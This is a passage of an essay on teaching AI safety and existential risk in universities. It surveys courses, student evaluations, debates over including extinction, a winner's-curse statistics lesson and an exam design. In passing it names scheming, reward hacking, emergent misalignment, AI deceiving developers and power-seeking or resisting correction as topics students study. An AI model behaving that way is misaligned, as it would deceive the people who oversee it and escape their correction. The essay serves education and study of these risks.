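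The readings did include the argument and some criticism of it. For the session on scheming, students had Carlsmith's 2023 report, and Marius Hobbhahn, who had talked to academics in Tübingen about safety, was one of two guest lecturers. The list for recursive self-improvement contained several papers on an "intelligence explosion" and two essays by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, "The Case Against the Singularity" from 2020 and "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" from 2025. The titles suggest that he changed his mind.

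Students in Harvard's first AI safety course spent much of their effort on experiments. The head teaching assistant describes the assignments in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Applicants had to reproduce a result on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Midway through the course, students reproduced one of five other papers and changed something, such as the model or the wording of the prompts, to see whether the result held up. They finished with a research paper of five to ten pages and a poster.

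Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) includes a study of "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a hidden trait from another model's output. For example, a preference for owls can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. Two groups looked for ways to identify an unknown model from its answers to a few questions. Students can do all of this work without believing in existential risk.

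Harvard's course offered up to about $500 to cover the costs of each final project, although most students used much less. The company Thinking Machines gave students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) access to its service for training models. A university without a budget or a sponsor would have to set cheaper assignments.

### How other courses divide their time

Stanford's *CS120* (2024), an older introductory course, covered a wider range of topics over 11 weeks. After a class on what "safe AI" means, students spent two weeks on rewards, human preferences and training data. The fourth week, titled "Beyond the Hype", covered attacks on AI systems and present-day needs. The next three weeks covered safety-critical decisions, interpretability, ethics and testing, and the eighth covered technical governance and people's tendency to treat AI as human. The last classes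 were about whether an intelligent system would want anything, how to trace a model's behaviour to its causes, and how people could supervise systems more advanced than today's.

Of the 18 required classes, the two most relevant to existential risk covered what AI might want and how to supervise advanced systems. The course page used the term "existential risk" in its diversity statement, which noted that white men in rich countries had written much of the literature on the subject. The teachers had therefore chosen readings by a broader range of authors, and asked students to consider how writers' social positions affect their opinions. Students took weekly quizzes and completed a project, which could be an experiment, a literature review or a policy recommendation.

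A course can also teach power-seeking as a mathematical topic. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto for 2026–27, runs for twelve weeks, the last two of which are for project presentations. The tenth week covers agency and decision theory, including instrumental goals, power-seeking and corrigibility, which means that a system allows people to correct it or shut it down. The suggested readings include *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

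Students can't tell from the word "alignment" in a course title how much they will hear about extinction. UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) is called "AI Alignment" and covers learning from human demonstrations, preferences and feedback. Its description gives "both safety and practicality" as reasons for studying the subject.

Not every safety course involves programming. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, describe a graduate elective at a Japanese science and engineering university that had no coding exercises. It met for three and a half hours a week over seven weeks:

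1. The basics of machine learning
2. More advanced machine learning and simple generative models
3. How a language model works, and an overview of alignment
4. Student presentations, and a guest talk on agents and corrigibility
5. The main technical problems of alignment
6. Testing, governance and artificial general intelligence, and a guest talk on the safety of agents
7. Final presentations

For the final project, each team chose a possible failure of an AI system and worked out whom it could harm, how to test for it and what might reduce the risk. This was closer to planning an experiment than running one, but it let students with little programming experience take part. Tan and colleagues designed the course after comparing selected courses in Japan and abroad. Those in Japan tended to emphasise ethics and general knowledge of AI, while the foreign ones more often had students test systems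 for faults. Tan and colleagues call the comparison illustrative, so it can't show how common either kind of course is.

Universities also offer much shorter courses. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasted five days in October, with three hours of lectures on each of the first four. Yoshua Bengio was among the guest lecturers, and David Krueger was a guest tutor.

### Reading groups and courses outside the degree

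Students can also learn about safety outside university courses. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs an eight-week reading group called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Its summer curriculum begins with a self-paced introduction to machine learning. Participants then study how fast AI is improving and when AGI might arrive, followed by "outer alignment" (giving a system the right goal) and "inner alignment" (getting it to learn that goal). The programme also covers threat models (accounts of how a disaster could happen), technical remedies and policy.

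BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs courses for people who want to work on problems such as AI safety. The early units of its *AI Alignment* course (2023) introduced machine learning, AGI, badly specified rewards and instrumental convergence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, originally designed the course. A stated aim was to help participants find their next steps in the field, whereas a university course usually has to serve people who will never work on safety.

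These programmes follow the argument for existential risk more closely than Harvard or Stanford did. The first half of MAIA's curriculum covers the argument's premises about AI's capabilities and goals. In 2023, BlueDot Impact introduced its students to instrumental convergence within the first few units. Most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with the term.

The practical work is lighter, at least at MIT, where the reading group assigns no work outside its weekly meetings. A student who attended only the reading group could explain why a model might deceive its developers but might never have tested one. A Harvard student could have reproduced an experiment on misalignment after only a session or two on why some people connect misalignment with extinction. Many students probably do both, since a student group and a university course can easily attract the same people.

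### What students say they learned

The Harvard students rated their course highly. In the official evaluation by Harvard (2025), 44 of 65 students responded, and the 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Students rated the feedback on their work lower, at 3.59. These ratings don't measure how much the students learned.

The written comments suggest that the course affected students differently. One student wrote that it had strengthened their desire to work on AI safety. Another had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI" and left cautiously optimistic. A third, who had not been very frightened of AI beforehand, valued the course but said it did not change their research interests. One critic wrote that the course took the industry's safety research "as gospel", and that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged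 controversial discussion.

The teaching staff also ran an informal survey, which 21 of 69 students answered. The head teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarise the replies. Many students reported a clearer understanding of safety. Some were more interested in researching it, while for others the course confirmed an interest they already had. The summary does not include the number of students in each group.

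Selection makes these results hard to interpret. The course attracted 274 expressions of interest, several times the number of students who took it, and applicants had to finish a research exercise before it began. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak told readers they were probably already aware of a significant chance that AI would profoundly change the world. If half the class goes on to work in AI safety, many of them might have done so anyway. Fourteen students said they took the course to meet a departmental requirement, but they could probably have met it with a different course.

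Results from such a class may not carry over to a compulsory one. The head teaching assistant thought the course would have gone less well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and cared little about grades. If Ruth set the same assignments in her introductory course, she would be teaching students who had enrolled to learn about regression.

The evidence from the Japanese course is similar. Of its 35 students, 19 answered a survey at the end, and 16 of those said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety. Two said they had not achieved it at all. Because 16 students did not answer, the share of the whole class who would say they had achieved it could be anywhere from 46 percent (16 of 35) to 91 percent (32 of 35). Several students asked for some coding. One team later turned its project into a peer-reviewed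 workshop paper, but a strong team's success does not show what the typical student learned.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may over-represent satisfied students, and that without a test at the start they can't attribute any gains to the course. The Harvard surveys have the same weakness. Both sets of results also come from the end of the course, too early to show whether it affected anyone's career.

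A course with more qualified applicants than seats could produce much better evidence by admitting students by lottery. If 140 applicants passed Harvard's entry exercise for 70 seats, the 70 who missed out would be a fair comparison group. Both groups could take a test of safety knowledge at the start and end of the semester, and report two years later what they were working on. With groups this size, the study could reliably detect only a large effect on careers, such as a rise from 30 to 53 percent in the share working on safety, so several universities would need to pool their results. They would also have to ask the rejected applicants whether they had watched the lectures online, since anyone who learned the material that way would make the course look less effective than it was.

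## How safety should be taught

Teachers disagree about where AI safety belongs in a degree, whether a technical course should discuss human extinction, and whether a teacher who does so is recruiting students to a cause. No published trial appears to have compared ways of teaching AI safety, so they have to argue from experience and from research on computing ethics, which universities have taught for much longer.

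### In every course or in its own

Many of the AI educators in a 2025 consultation wanted ethics in every AI course. Cowit and colleagues held 32 roundtables with 202 experts, 64 of whom discussed course content and teaching methods. One said ethics "should be infused throughout the entire curriculum". Graduates recalled that a single elective had left them unprepared for ethical problems at work.

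The consultation is evidence of what committed teachers want, but not of what works. The organisers chose people already involved in AI education, used Google's Gemini to summarise the transcripts, and write that their recommendations are "not assertions of best practices". The experts discussed ethics in general, including bias, privacy and the energy that models use, rather than loss of control.

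An embedded module reaches students who would never choose a safety elective, and it lets them study a problem right after the technique that causes it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) summarises evidence from ethics teaching. At Harvard, 85 percent of students agreed that an ethics lecture inside a technical course had increased their interest in the moral issues. A 2023 study found that a first module had reliable benefits, but that extra modules in the same term did not make students feel more able to deal with ethical issues. Scores fell between terms, and a new module raised them again. These results are self-reported and do not test skill, but they favour one module in each of several courses over several modules in one.

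Lecturers object that their syllabuses are already full. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, replies that lecturers have made room in equally crowded courses, and that a discussion after a proof can take ten to fifteen minutes. One example uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can check every possible program for any interesting feature of its behaviour. Students could ask what a company means when it says it has verified that an AI system is aligned. They should also learn that the theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. Fifteen minutes is enough to discuss that question, but not the whole argument about extinction and the replies to it.

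Some experts in the consultation also said that they and their colleagues had no training in teaching ethics. They suggested giving staff time off from other teaching to prepare, and working with philosophers and social scientists. Dougherty argues that a lecturer can pose a question without being an authority on it. This approach works less well for existential risk, because a lecturer who doesn't know the argument for the risk can't correct a student who thinks it depends on machines being conscious. Field's survey suggests that many lecturers would need to study the argument first.

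A stand-alone course needs only one well-prepared teacher and has time for experiments. The head teaching assistant for Harvard's course recommends the format to other universities in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. But even a semester is short. Boaz Barak called his Harvard course a "tasting menu" in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, and worried that students learn less when classes become too philosophical. Most students also don't take an elective, and universities are unlikely to require a safety course soon. Dougherty cites a study of 100 American computing degrees, which found that only 55 percent required any ethics teaching.

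Neither format guarantees that students learn the right lesson. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students who had taken ethics training felt more able to make a difference, but were also somewhat more inclined to see social problems as technical puzzles. The study did not record how their teachers had taught them, and the training may not have caused either attitude. Still, the tendency to see social problems as technical puzzles is a particular danger in a machine learning course, where the answer to most problems is an algorithm.

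The dispute is easier to settle when a department plans the whole degree together. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) proposes teaching ethics, law and policy at every technical stage instead of in separate courses. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026), a review of AI courses, looks at the connections between courses as well as the courses themselves, and does not assume that each should cover everything equally. The second approach suits safety better. Every student could take a short module in the main machine learning course, and those who want to work on safety could take an elective.

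### Whether extinction belongs in a technical course

Some experts in the field would leave extinction out. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards and Lajoie, academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas, who works at Google, make the familiar objection that a focus on extinction may distract from AI's present dangers. In a 2023 letter, *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, the education company DeepLearning.AI expresses respect for Hinton and Bengio but struggles to see "any meaningful risk" of extinction, and lists bias, inaccurate outputs and lost jobs as real dangers. Price (2023), who rejects such dismissals, quotes a description of the danger as "a purely hypothetical risk" from a *Washington Post* article about Stanford and other elite schools.

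The concern about distraction is more serious in a classroom than in a newspaper. The readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could worry about both extinction and present harms, but a lecturer who spends an hour on extinction can't spend that hour on fairness.

Lecturers may also lack the expertise to teach questions about politics and history, such as whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time or whether people could recover from losing control. Other departments can teach these. *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department* describes a 2023 course that combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of technology. At the University of Chicago, an astrophysicist helped teach a course called "Are We Doomed?", which the writer Rivka Galchen attended.

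Technical safety can also be taught without discussing existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophers' concerns about extinction into five technical problems: avoiding side effects, preventing reward hacking, supervising systems at scale, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. A lecturer can explain all five using a cleaning robot as the example.

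But that history is also a reason to mention extinction. Students who learn methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors will reasonably ask why anyone expects to need them. Machine learning students can also judge the technical premises, such as whether training produces stable goals, better than philosophy students can. Many will have already heard the claim that AI could cause extinction, since most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about it. If a lecturer avoids the subject, students will have to learn about it from films and social media.

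These reasons justify one session, probably late in the course. Yu-Xiang Wang's course on generative AI at UC San Diego took this approach in its twelfth lecture. According to the slides, *Existential Threats* (Wang, 2025), a student presented the case for worry and Wang asked the rest of the class whether they agreed.

The lecture also tied safety to ordinary technical material. In one exercise, a robot crosses a grid with a reward of 1 in one square and a penalty of 1 in another. If each step carries a penalty of 0.04, the robot's best plan is to take a careful route to the reward. If each step carries a penalty of 2, its best plan is to leave by the nearest exit, even if that is the penalty square. Students can see how changing one number in the reward produces behaviour nobody wanted, and then discuss how far this applies to much more capable systems.

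### Teaching or recruiting

A lecturer who puts extinction on the syllabus signals that it deserves attention, and students know that the same person will mark their work. Even a format meant to be fair can push people one way. Kestin and Soares designed their Harvard event to be "two-sided", but nobody on stage had the job of arguing that the risk is small, and the newcomers who changed their estimates all raised them.

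Opinions could shift further in an ordinary class than they could in that audience. Before the event, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. But a shift in opinion doesn't by itself prove that a lesson was biased, because people who hear a good argument for the first time ought to change their minds.

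Teachers can also have interests of their own. Barak, who also works at OpenAI, tried not to teach his course only from that company's perspective. Partway through the semester, the course had seven confirmed outside speakers, four from Anthropic or Google DeepMind and three from organisations that test or study AI safety. They varied more by employer than by profession. An economist or a historian who doubts the argument for existential risk would have added more variety than another engineer.

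Dougherty considers politicisation the most serious objection to teaching ethics in technical courses, and accepts that one-sided teaching destroys trust, but argues that leaving out the implications of a technical result is also a choice about what students should think the subject includes. Dougherty proposes that teachers pose questions, analyse real systems rather than denounce them, and mark students on their reasoning, but admits that the case rests on argument rather than data.

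*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) advises teachers to explain the strengths and limits of each ethical theory instead of trying to show that one is superior. That advice needs adjusting for existential risk, which is partly a factual matter. Giving each side half the time would mislead students wherever the evidence favours one side. A lecturer can be fairer by going through the argument for existential risk premise by premise and explaining which premises are proved and which are disputed. Students should also read work by proponents of each side, such as Carlsmith for the argument and Thorstad against it.

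Labels make this harder. Wang told the class that it had "better hear both sides", but the slides called one side "AI Doomers" and ended by asking, "Are you an AI Doomer or Boomer?" That question encourages students to pick a side, whereas asking which premise they find weakest would give them something to investigate.

Wang also asked whether concern about extinction follows the logic of Pascal's wager, which says that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. This is a good objection to discuss because it applies to someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-billion chance and worries only because the loss would be so large, but not to someone who puts the chance at 5 percent, which would be alarming for any disaster.

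### A lesson on picking the winner

The following lesson needs only basic statistics. A company trains 100 candidate models, tests them all and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the model's true quality plus an error, which might come from the particular questions in the test. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. What true quality should students expect the released model to have?

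1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.414.
2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The exact figure is the integral of x × 100 × φ(x) × Φ(x)<sup>99</sup>, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Students can check it roughly without calculus. The highest draw is below x only if all 100 are, which has probability Φ(x)<sup>100</sup>. This reaches one half at about 2.46, so that is the median, and the mean is slightly higher.
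3. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.414 × 2.508, or about 3.55.
4. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way. Given only the total, there is no reason to expect one to be larger than the other, so each makes up half of it on average. The winner's expected true quality is about 1.77.

The last step surprises many people because the errors average zero across all 100 models. But the winner's error doesn't average zero, because a lucky error helped it win. If quality and error have different variances, the share of the score due to quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to study the learned scores that developers use to train language models.

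If the winner is given a new test, its expected score is 1.77, half what it was, because the luck that helped it win is not expected to repeat. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model does well on the data used to choose it and worse on new data. Ordinary training overfits for a similar reason. It searches a vast number of possible settings for the one that best fits the training data, including chance patterns in that data. The exact numbers don't apply there because the settings are not independent of one another, but the remedy in both cases is to keep some test data that nobody uses for choosing.

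*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on separate questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Students can compare this with the classroom model, where using sixteen times as many questions would cut the variance of the error to 1/16 of its original value, and the winner's score would exceed its true quality by only about 0.15 instead of 1.77.

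Public rankings have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. For the paper, researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

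Students should then work out what happens when the company tests more candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winner's score becomes more misleading, but the winner keeps getting better. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that when errors are normally distributed, picking the highest score can't make true quality fall. Wahi (2026) gives a simpler case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where a test overstates every model by the same amount, so all the scores are wrong but the ranking is correct.

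Different errors can give a worse result. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if extremely large errors are common enough relative to extremely high quality, selecting for ever higher scores selects almost entirely for error. The chosen model is then no better on average than one picked at random. The scoring models they tested did not appear to produce such extreme values, although they think that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice. True quality can also fall, as in a 2023 study cited by Wahi, where further training raised a model's score while an independent measure of its quality got worse. An imperfect score is a reason to check for problems, but it doesn't prove that optimising the score will lead to disaster.

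### From the lesson to a claim about extinction

Students might leave this lesson thinking it proves that AI is dangerous. To prevent that, the lecturer can ask small groups to list what else must be true before the result supports a claim about extinction. Wang's lecture raises four useful questions: whether weak models can train strong ones, whether AI can improve itself, whether the benefits of scale will continue, and whether AI can deceive. None of them covers recovery, so students will have to add that themselves. They can then compare their lists with this one, which is current as of December 2026.

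| Premise | Status | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the highest noisy score overstates quality | Demonstrated, by proof and measurement | Scores on fresh tests |
| Optimising a score harder can make true quality fall | Demonstrated in some systems, disputed as a general rule | Independent measures of quality as training continues |
| Training can produce a system that pursues the wrong goal, not just a worse system | Demonstrated in simple agents, disputed for advanced AI | Behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and studies of models' inner workings |
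| Developers will build AI able to take control from people | Disputed | Tests of long, realistic tasks, and how fast results improve |
| Such AI would seek power or resist correction | Disputed, with some examples from artificial scenarios | Whether these behaviours appear in ordinary use and grow with ability |
| People would fail to stop it | Disputed | How often monitors catch deliberately planted misbehaviour, and how companies handle real incidents |
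| Humanity would never recover | Disputed, and impossible to test directly | Detailed scenarios, and how societies have recovered from past disasters |

The lesson supports only the first premise. The gap between the second and third premises is the easiest to miss. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal is a different kind of problem from a product that disappoints because it writes worse essays than its score suggests.

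"Disputed" does not mean the chance is 50 percent. Students can assign their own probability to each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply these probabilities. They should also know that rejecting the premise about power doesn't bring the total risk to zero, as Critch and Krueger's account shows.

### Where to begin

Opening with extinction gets students' attention and shows them why some researchers care about safety. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory course that began with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about a machine that maximises the production of paperclips. Students then wrote about instrumental convergence and whether such a machine could be evil. But students may take sides before they know the argument, or suspect that the lecturer wants to convert them. Marius Hobbhahn found that academics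 took him less seriously when he began with existential risk.

Students accept lessons about present failures more easily. Dougherty cites a review which found that students resist ethics teaching about situations they feel powerless to change. They could fix a speech recogniser that fails people with strong accents. But students who see only such examples may conclude that ordinary testing can solve every safety problem, and extinction may then seem like an unrelated topic.

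Students can check every step of a technical problem whatever they believe about AI. The researchers who rated introductions for Gates and Burns also preferred technical texts. But students may extend the certainty of the proof to claims it doesn't support, or enjoy the mathematics without asking why it matters. The list of premises helps prevent the first mistake, and the Chatbot Arena example helps prevent the second.

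It is probably best to teach the technical problem first, then a present failure, then the argument about extinction. A large department could test this by randomly assigning 300 students to three versions of the same class, each using a different order. With 100 students in each version, it could reliably detect a difference in average exam marks of about 0.4 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2 ÷ 100)).

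### An exam that doesn't ask for beliefs

Students should take the exam in person, because a language model can write a good essay on AI risk. After abolishing exams, Pisan asked groups of students to design a fair grading system for such a course. Of the groups whose proposed weightings Pisan recorded, all but one brought back some kind of test, whether supervised, handwritten, oral or quiz-based.

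The exam could have four parts, with 20 marks in total:

1. Set out the argument for existential risk as numbered premises, in words that its supporters would accept (6 marks).
2. Give the best objection to one premise (6 marks).
3. Give the best reply to that objection (4 marks).
4. Name one possible finding from the next five years that should make the premise more believable, and one that should make it less believable (4 marks).

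A student loses marks in the first part for writing that machines will become conscious and hate people, and in the second for objecting only that the idea is science fiction. The marks don't depend on how worried the student is or how sound their doubts are. A strong answer might use Thorstad's point that agents often don't pursue what would help them. For example, few people rob banks. The reply could be that robbers usually expect to be caught, while a system that plans better than its overseers might not.

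Students could still memorise a stock answer. The review that Dougherty cites found that students who see no value in ethics teaching tend to satisfy the marking scheme without engaging with the questions. A better test would be an unfamiliar argument with a flaw in it, such as "A model chosen for its high score is worse than it looks. Companies choose models this way. Their models will therefore escape human control." A student who understood the lesson would accept the first sentence as true on average, but point out that the argument includes nothing about goals, power or people's ability to respond.

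The lecturer can also check the marking for bias. Students would record their opinions on AI risk under a code number, and someone else would compare the marks of worried and sceptical students after grading. A large gap could mean that one group had studied harder, but it would be a good reason to ask a colleague who disagrees with the lecturer about AI risk to re-mark a sample.

Ruth could fit all this into her introductory course with one 75-minute class and one exam question. Evidence would support some of her choices, and others would be matters of judgement.

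| Ruth's choice | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|
| Teach one safety class and ask colleagues to teach others in later terms | Evidence from ethics modules, but only from students' own reports |
| Start with the selection problem | Mostly judgement, with weak support from about 28 researchers' ratings of texts |
| Warn students that a winning score is inflated | Strong evidence, from the proof and from Hu and Tang's measurements |
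| Spend 30 of the 75 minutes on extinction | Judgement about the best use of class time |
| Avoid labels, declare her interests and give her own opinion last | Judgement |
| Hold the exam in person | Judgement, shared by most of the groups in Pisan's class |
| Mark reasoning and ignore beliefs | Judgement, which Dougherty supports with argument but not data |
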